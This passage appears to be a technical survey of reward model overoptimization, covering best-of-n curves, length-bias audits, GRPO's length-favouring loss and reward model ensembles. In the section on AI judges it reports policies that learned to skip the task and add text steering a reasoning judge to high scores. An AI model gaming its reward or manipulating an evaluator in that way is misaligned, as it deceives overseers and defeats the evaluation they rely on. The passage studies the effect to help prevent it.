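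Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the KL penalty weight λ. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

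The RL formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the curve and the use of d, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on how the answers in the data compare with each other, so it leaves the probability of every other answer almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A policy can minimise the loss by giving each of these two answers 50%, or by giving almost all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial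 probability to answers outside the data.

Smaller models overoptimized more. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of it almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the original experiment. This result therefore need not conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

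### When the curve takes another shape

Answer quality often rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a reward model, but the fall is not inevitable. Wahi points out that a constant error does no harm because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The effect of other errors depends on where in the ranking they occur.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work this out for best-of-n and similar methods. They sort the starting policy's answers by proxy reward and ask how the average gold reward changes from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Increasing n shifts the selection towards the top, which leads to four possible curves:

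| Gold reward from the bottom of the ranking to the top | Gold reward as n increases |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps rising |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Rises, then falls |
| Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises |
| Falls throughout | Falls from the start |

The second row shows the familiar overoptimization pattern. If the decline starts low enough in the ranking, even n = 2 does harm, and the curve has no rising part. In the third row, a developer who gave up after an early decline would miss a later improvement.

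Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward, but this is too general. It holds if the relationship in the left column turns at most once. Suppose answers at percentile u of the ranking (from 0 to 1) have a gold reward of 2u − 2u³⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰⁰. The gold reward then rises over most of the ranking, falls in the top 11%, and rises again in the top 0.4%. Its average is 0.94 for n = 1, 1.39 for n = 5, 0.58 for n = 150 and 1.82 for n = 10,000. Such a scorer may be unusual, but the example shows that a fall after a peak doesn't prove the decline will continue.

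In experiments with trained reward models, optimizing against some proxies produced the usual peak in gold reward, while optimizing against others lowered it from the start, so the unoptimized policy was the best choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar peak when the gold standard is the correct answer rather than a model's opinion. When several reward models selected answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the share of correct answers rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers, n, grew.

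A developer can trace the best-of-n curve before training anything. The starting policy writes N answers to each prompt, and both the proxy and a gold judge score them. With the answers sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where gᵢ is the gold reward of the answer in position i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that answer i is the highest-ranked of n answers drawn at random. One batch of graded answers therefore gives the whole curve up to n = N. At 2.4 cents per grade, 256 answers to each of 100 prompts cost about $610 and cover distances up to 4.5 nats.

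A fall in this curve is a clear sign that the reward model already ranks some ordinary answers badly. A steady rise is weaker evidence that it ranks answers well, because the batch will miss flaws that are still rare in the starting policy's answers.

### AI judges and reasoning

Two studies from 2026 repeat the design with current models and AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

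When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the results resembled those of 2022. Most policies eventually earned the maximum proxy reward of 9, while the gold reward rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, by contrast, the gold reward kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the best-scoring policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to score its answers highly. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected by hand. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy's answers on a public benchmark.

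The likely reason is that these judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and so picked up many of its weaknesses. These shared errors don't show up in the proxy–gold gap. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without copying the gold judge's reasoning, produced the usual rise and fall.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO to train policies on creative writing. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better of two stories that the current policy had just written, and the policy trained on these choices. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Judges larger than the policy still improved the results. When the judges did not reason before choosing, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked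 at 1,488 points with a judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

In this study, reasoning made judges more accurate on a fixed test but usually worse for training. In seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained by the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak, and the average lead across all eight was 126 points. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' results, but the reasoning judges here had learned by reinforcement learning alone. The policies they trained also declined more after the peak. The gold judge didn't reason either, which may have favoured the non-reasoning judges. When a different large model compared some of the best outputs, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

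Both studies show that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how far a judge can be optimized. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but with rubrics written by the gold judge, scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet the gold reward rose sharply with this judge and collapsed with the larger one. Raychev and colleagues found that a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The 2022 experiments offered weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust, but those models all had the same design and training method.

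The newer results also reopen the question of policy size. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when the record ended at about step 460. With non-reasoning judges, larger policies simply reached higher gold rewards. The study has no reliable record of KL distance, so it can't rule out that the larger policies peaked sooner because they moved away from the initial policy faster. A step limit found with a small policy may still be too late for a larger one.

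A weaker penalty helped in these experiments. The highest gold rating reached in 260 steps was 378 points with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and over 1,100 with a coefficient of 0.002. This result is expected if a penalty works like early stopping and the runs were too short to reach overoptimization, because a strong penalty would then only limit useful learning.

### Forecasting a peak from a pilot run

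None of these studies provides values of α and β that a developer can look up, because the values depend on the reward model, its data and the training method. Developers have to estimate them from a pilot run with a gold reward. Dividing the RL formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, which is easy to fit because it is a straight line in log d.

Suppose a pilot run gives a gold reward of 1.00 standard deviations at 1 nat and 1.445 at 4 nats. At 1 nat, d = 1 and log d = 0, so α = 1.00. At 4 nats, d = 2 and R/d = 0.7225, so β = (1 − 0.7225)/0.693 = 0.40. These values put the forecast peak in gold reward at 20 nats.

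An error of 0.05 in the second measurement could put the predicted peak anywhere between 13 and 33 nats. With 300 prompts, an error of this size is ordinary if the changes for individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 1. The curve is so flat near the top that stopping at either end of this range would still give at least 96% of the best possible gain, provided the formula holds. More checkpoints, especially past 4 nats, would narrow the range. If the pilot continues until the gold reward falls, it shows the peak directly, and the formula is needed only to predict the effect of a larger reward model or more data.

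The formula is least dependable when the gold model itself is wrong. Gao and colleagues report the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". With 10 samples, it selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it selected a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

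The original experiment also used GPT-3 models, mostly a single set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. The general pattern has since appeared with newer models, other training methods and a gold reward based on correct answers, so it is reasonable to expect it by default. The exact RL formula has less support, because the 2024 fits couldn't distinguish it from a quadratic and the 2026 studies of AI judges don't test it.

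A forecast also assumes that the policy will keep making the same kinds of errors it made in the pilot. This assumption failed for the policies that learned to mislead their judges, because a curve fitted to their first 700 steps would not have predicted the jump that followed. A pilot can therefore help estimate how long the run should be and when to check it more often, but the run still needs gold measurements and people to read a sample of its answers.

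## Testing the reward model for length bias and other errors

A pilot run can show roughly when the gold reward will peak, but doesn't identify the errors the policy will exploit. Developers can test the reward model for specific errors before training starts. The best-studied error is a preference for long answers, which any policy can satisfy by writing more.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

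In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's preferences between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good answer and a deliberately worse one.

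To separate the effect of length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They also trained policies with length as the only reward and, in another test, picked the longest of eight answers from the starting policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before → after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
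| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting policy: PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% and 53% figures are based on a small overlap in answer length, because PPO had moved most WebGPT and Stack answers out of the starting policy's length bands. Runs with a KL penalty three times as strong gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%, so length still dominated on two of the three datasets. Stack answers had little room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

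The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this formula scored within one or two points of those trained on a reward model, a difference within the noise for 500 prompts.

The judges were prompted OpenAI models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the length-only policy's wins, because longer answers did worse on WebGPT. The policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with description. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

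The training data modestly favored longer answers, and the reward models exaggerated that preference. The longer answer was better in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% of Stack's and 63% of RLCD's. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the reward models' scores and answer length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Most comparisons were hard to learn, and the reward models stayed close to chance on them. The longer answer was better in most of the pairs they ranked confidently, but worse in most of the pairs they confidently got wrong.

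### Balanced data, penalties and a separate output for length

The most direct remedy for length bias is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

| Effect of balancing | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
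| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| New policy's win rate against standard PPO | no result | 57% | 44% |

This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won more often. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it barely reduced the bias. Another change to the data was to add pairs in which the rejected answer is a good reply to some other prompt. This cut the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy, but the resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, so it didn't work everywhere either.

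A length penalty subtracts from the reward for each token without changing the reward model. In the 2023 experiments, PPO with a penalty failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with those from standard PPO.

Penalizing length can also introduce other errors. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

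The reward model in that experiment was already biased against hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had tested it and four others in *One Bias After Another*, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of uncertainty. Hedges also take up tokens, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the bias inside the reward model. Their model has two outputs, or heads, that share everything except the last layer. One head, Q, should capture quality, and the other, S, should capture length. Training lowers the usual comparison loss on the sum Q + S, plus three further terms:

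|corr(Q, length)| − corr(S, length) + |w_Q · w_S|

The first term pushes the correlation between Q and length towards zero. The second strengthens the correlation between S and length, and the third keeps the two heads' weights, w_Q and w_S, at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q.

The correlation between score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. For most answer lengths, GPT-4 rated policies trained on Q higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even after the researchers had tuned length penalties and reward clipping for the policies trained on the ordinary model. Eight students compared policies with similar average answer lengths and also preferred the ones trained on Q.

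Q still favours longer answers despite the near-zero correlation. On the test set, the better answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs. Q ranked 82.4% of those pairs correctly but only 45.4% of the others. These figures imply that Q preferred the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers. The loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so Q can still prefer longer answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues warn that corrections based on pooled statistics may therefore fail under best-of-n, which always compares answers to one prompt.

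Corrections for length bias can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths questions, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded correct one (477 words). An older reward model picked the concise correct answer at chance rates but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, did worse with the padded answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) found that the best correction for a range of attributes also varies between reward models and datasets. A fix tuned on one model can therefore make another worse.

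Fein and colleagues' own remedy is to find the average difference between the reward model's internal activations for padded and concise answers, then remove that component before computing the score. This narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy. The same method reduced biases related to hedging and answer position, but it did not work well on sycophancy or sensitivity to particular models' writing styles.

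Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction raised length-adjusted win rates, but at small KL distances the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Its win rate still rose and then fell as KL distance grew, and the correction may have made overoptimization worse. Length predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. The researchers hypothesize that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

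### When the training loss makes answers longer

Answers can get longer even when the reward doesn't favor length. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among correct answers, the same division reinforces short ones more.

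*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that, as a result, training only on wrong answers encourages longer outputs, while training only on correct ones encourages shorter outputs.

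To test the effect, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off. They then replaced the division by length with division by a constant, and stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. This version, called Dr. GRPO, prevented the continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

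This raises a doubt about the 2023 results, because Singhal and colleagues used TRL, one of the five affected libraries. Some of the growth in answer length in their runs may have come from the loss. But they also trained a policy for harmlessness, where the reward model's correlation with length was about −0.3, and its answers didn't get longer. The loss alone was evidently too weak to overcome a mild bias toward short answers in runs of 150 to 200 steps. The comparison within length bands also holds regardless of what caused the growth, since it shows how much the reward model rewarded the extra length.

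| Check | Reward overpays length | Loss favours long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that best-of-n selects | Longer as n grows | No trend in length |
| Reward and length, at equal quality | Positive correlation | No correlation |
| Where growth is greatest | High-scoring answers | Low-scoring answers |
| Short rerun with a constant divisor | Growth continues | Growth stops |

The best-of-n check is the cleanest because it involves no training loss. The rerun should start from the same checkpoint and change only the divisor, because Dr. GRPO's second change affects how much weight each prompt gets, which could confuse the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. But length bias in either the reward model or the loss can produce that symptom, and both can be present in the same run. With a learned reward,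 it makes sense to test the reward model before changing the loss.

### When longer answers are better

Growth in length is sometimes worth having. In the maths experiment, length and reward rose together at first under both versions of GRPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, also tend to prefer longer, more complete answers, according to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. But such votes can be gamed. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. Meta's released version later ranked far lower.

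Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT samples include both kinds of growth in length. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the starting policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote a paragraph that ended by attributing this mostly to choice and comfort.

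Developers can test whether a long answer is padded by shortening it while keeping every relevant fact and step. If a gold judge rates the short version just as highly, the extra text was padding. For questions with known answers, developers can also compare the accuracy of long and short answers to the same prompt. Reasoning needs this check too, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that gave higher scores to longer reasoning steps even when the logic was the same.

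Length shouldn't affect a reward model's score when correctness stays the same, which is the standard Fein and colleagues use. Zero correlation between score and length is the wrong goal, because if better answers tend to be longer, a model that achieves it has to underrate some of them.

### An audit for any suspected feature

The same standard applies to other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts several of them, including line breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. Developers can also test for any other feature they can count or edit, such as the creature words that OpenAI's personality reward favoured or agreement with an opinion in the prompt.

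An audit can test a feature in three ways:

1. **Compare answers of equal quality.** The policy writes many answers to each prompt, and a gold judge scores them. Among answers to the same prompt with the same gold reward, the proxy reward shouldn't rise with the feature.
2. **Edit matched pairs.** An editor changes only the feature, leaving the content alone, and the reward model scores both versions. This gives stronger evidence because nothing else about the answer should differ.
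3. **Increase n in best-of-n.** The developer tracks the feature and the gold reward of the selected answers. This shows whether the bias matters when the reward model has to choose from many answers.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 100 | 6 | 4.2 |
| C | 200 | 4 | 4.4 |
| D | 200 | 6 | 5.4 |
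| E | 200 | 8 | 6.4 |
| F | 300 | 6 | 6.6 |
| G | 300 | 8 | 7.6 |
| H | 500 | 4 | 8.0 |

B, D and F have the same gold reward, but each extra 100 tokens adds 1.2 points to the proxy reward. C, D and E have the same length, and each extra 2 points of gold reward adds only 1.0. The proxy reward therefore rises more with 100 extra tokens than with a substantial improvement in quality.

The editor now adds 100 tokens of repetition to D. Its proxy reward rises from 5.4 to 6.6, which puts it above E, a better answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 1.2-point increase predicts that people will prefer the padded version to the original 77% of the time. If they choose each version half the time, the whole increase is error.

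The formula from the previous section gives the averages for best-of-n:

| n | Mean length (tokens) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 5.7 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 311 | 6.8 | 6.07 |
| 4 | 393 | 7.6 | 5.69 |
| 8 | 500 | 8.0 | 4.00 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers still improves quality despite the bias. By n = 4 the selected answers are slightly worse than average, and by n = 8 the reward model always picks H. Subtracting 1.2 points per 100 tokens would completely correct the scores in this example, because length bias is the reward model's only error here and it is linear. A real audit would average over many prompts. The batch priced earlier, with 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, would be enough for the first and third tests.

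Editing a response to create a test pair can introduce unintended differences. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) describes a test of a reward model on code that compared correct programs with versions containing deliberate errors. In the first attempt, the software that inserted the errors also tidied the formatting, so formatting alone helped to identify the faulty versions. Passing both versions through the same software avoids this problem.

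The code audit also found that the reward model scored a bare comment differently from a docstring (a description attached to a function) of the same length. Correcting for length cannot remove this difference. It is therefore worth lengthening text in several ways, such as adding repetition, caveats or relevant detail, because the reward model may give higher scores for only one of them.

After any correction, the best-of-n test needs repeating, with measurements of features other than the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the exploitation to another feature or lowers true quality. This holds even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known, because an optimized policy will write different answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough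 evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, under best-of-n or actual training, and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, but always choosing the longer answer can achieve much of that accuracy. On WebGPT, this rule is right 55.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the trained reward model. On the test set that Chen, Zhu and colleagues used, the figures are 66% and 70.1%.

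Overall accuracy also doesn't show which answers the errors involve. In the example above, the reward model correctly ranks 14 of the 21 pairs with different gold rewards, or 67%. Five of its seven errors involve H. If the test set contained no answers like H, accuracy would be 88%, and the developer would see no sign of a problem with the answer that best-of-8 always selects. Held-out comparisons miss such errors whenever optimization makes a rare kind of answer common.

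Accuracy doesn't measure the distance between scores either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's likely answers almost the same score. The minimum training time is proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes produced better policies than the true reward.

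In the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than non-reasoning judges at every size, but they usually trained worse policies. The accuracy test used pairs of human-written stories, whereas in training the judges compared stories written by the policy.

Their results also show that a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a better policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60% to about 83%. A policy trained with the improved judge reached 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original judge stood at 542. Across the eight matched comparisons, policies trained with reasoning judges finished an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with non-reasoning judges.

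The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the evidence doesn't show that reasoning itself is at fault. The advantage of the non-reasoning judges was statistically clear in only five of the eight comparisons. Their policies also had problems. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could rate such a policy highly despite the repetition across prompts.

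Rafailov and colleagues found that in direct alignment methods, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward had almost no relationship to the policy's win rate. The two were weakly related for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both.

Accuracy is still useful for rejecting reward models that have learned very little, and it is more informative when split by features such as length. The ordinary reward model in the ODIN study was right on 86.8% of pairs when the better answer was longer but only 39.3% when it was shorter, a bias that can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 70.1%. Developers can calculate this split from the comparisons they already have, then use best-of-n and a short pilot run to choose between the remaining reward models.

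## Using several reward models, or varying the reward

An audit finds only the errors that someone thought to test for. Training against an ensemble of several reward models can also reduce the effect of errors that nobody has identified, provided the models make different ones. Developers who use rubrics can instead vary which criteria count from one training step to the next, which takes less compute.

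### Combining several scores into one reward

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same reward model several times on the same comparisons, with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

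- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the score from the least favourable model
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c sets the price of disagreement

Suppose three reward models score three answers, and A is really the best:

| Answer | Scores | True worth | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
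| B | 3.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

If the policy can only write A or B, B scores higher under the mean, because the first model overrates it by 2.7 points, which raises its average by 0.9. A scores higher under the other two rules. But once the policy starts writing C, which all three models overrate, C scores highest under every rule. Penalizing disagreement doesn't lower C's score, because the models agree on it.

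With the variance penalty, A scores higher than B only if c is above about 0.12. The right value of c depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Constant offsets between the models' scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores, can cause a different problem for the minimum. If one model's scores for a prompt were all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum would always be that model's score, and the other models would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss, 0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because a constant offset changes every answer's average by the same amount.

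Like the proxy and gold judges discussed earlier, reward models can share an error s and also have individual errors. Averaging k models leaves s unchanged. If the individual errors are independent with standard deviation σ, averaging reduces their contribution to σ/√k, so four models cut it to a half and sixteen to a quarter. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. If the reward models are unbiased, the gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√k. If they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best under their biased average. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how much of the error is shared, and only experiments can show how much that is.

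### Tests with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues copied the design of the 2022 overoptimization experiments, using open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained five proxy reward models at each of three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters) on these labels, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, they also repeated the experiment with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

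The best-of-n experiments selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither label type led to overoptimization when the ensemble used its minimum score or a variance penalty, but using the mean score did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels.

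PPO was harder to control. After 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty had reduced overoptimization but not eliminated it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward. The ensembles' gold rewards also stayed stable when the noisy-label runs were extended to 10,000 steps with the small penalty.

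The choice of rule mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the PPO policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on single models 56.2% of the time, while the policy trained with the variance penalty beat them 63.1% of the time. For best-of-n, the figures were 72.3% and 73.8%. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. When PPO trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, but with a variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers like B, which one or two models overrated. A developer can also log this variance as a possible warning sign.

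Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model usually added little. Training five models and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss would be a poor substitute for an ensemble, because validation loss didn't predict which models were robust. In the best-of-n test with clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss was one of those that did not overoptimize.

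In the sample answers about the airport nearest Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided this loop, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south. If the small reward models in an ensemble can't check distances, the ensemble will not discourage the policy from inventing them.

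### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used real human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, and factual consistency labels for a third, summarising news articles. They also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, which is not the case in most ensembles. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which they grouped into ensembles of five with either the same pretraining seed or different ones.

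The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with only 26% for two models with different pretraining.

A second reward model also reveals less exploitation when it shares the first model's pretraining. Best-of-64 raised the selecting model's score from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored the selected summaries 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. A check using a model with the same pretraining would therefore have revealed a gap of 0.25 points, less than half the 0.53 points revealed by a model with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that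 the split-data test by Bai and colleagues may have understated exploitation for this reason.

The next table shows how often answers chosen by best-of-n beat the starting policy's answers, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Task and reward model size | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (n = 64), 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
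| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant (n = 32), 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did better than ordinary ensembles in every row, typically by about as much as ordinary ensembles had improved on a single model. How the scores were combined mattered less. For 3-billion-parameter summary models with different pretraining, taking the mean score won 90.0% of comparisons and taking the minimum won 88.3%.

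PPO again put more pressure on the ensembles. The researchers trained assistant policies for 20,000 steps at several KL penalty weights λ and measured the gold reward with the larger T5 model:

| λ | 220M: one model | 220M: same pretraining | 220M: different pretraining | 3B: one model | 3B: same pretraining | 3B: different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
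| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
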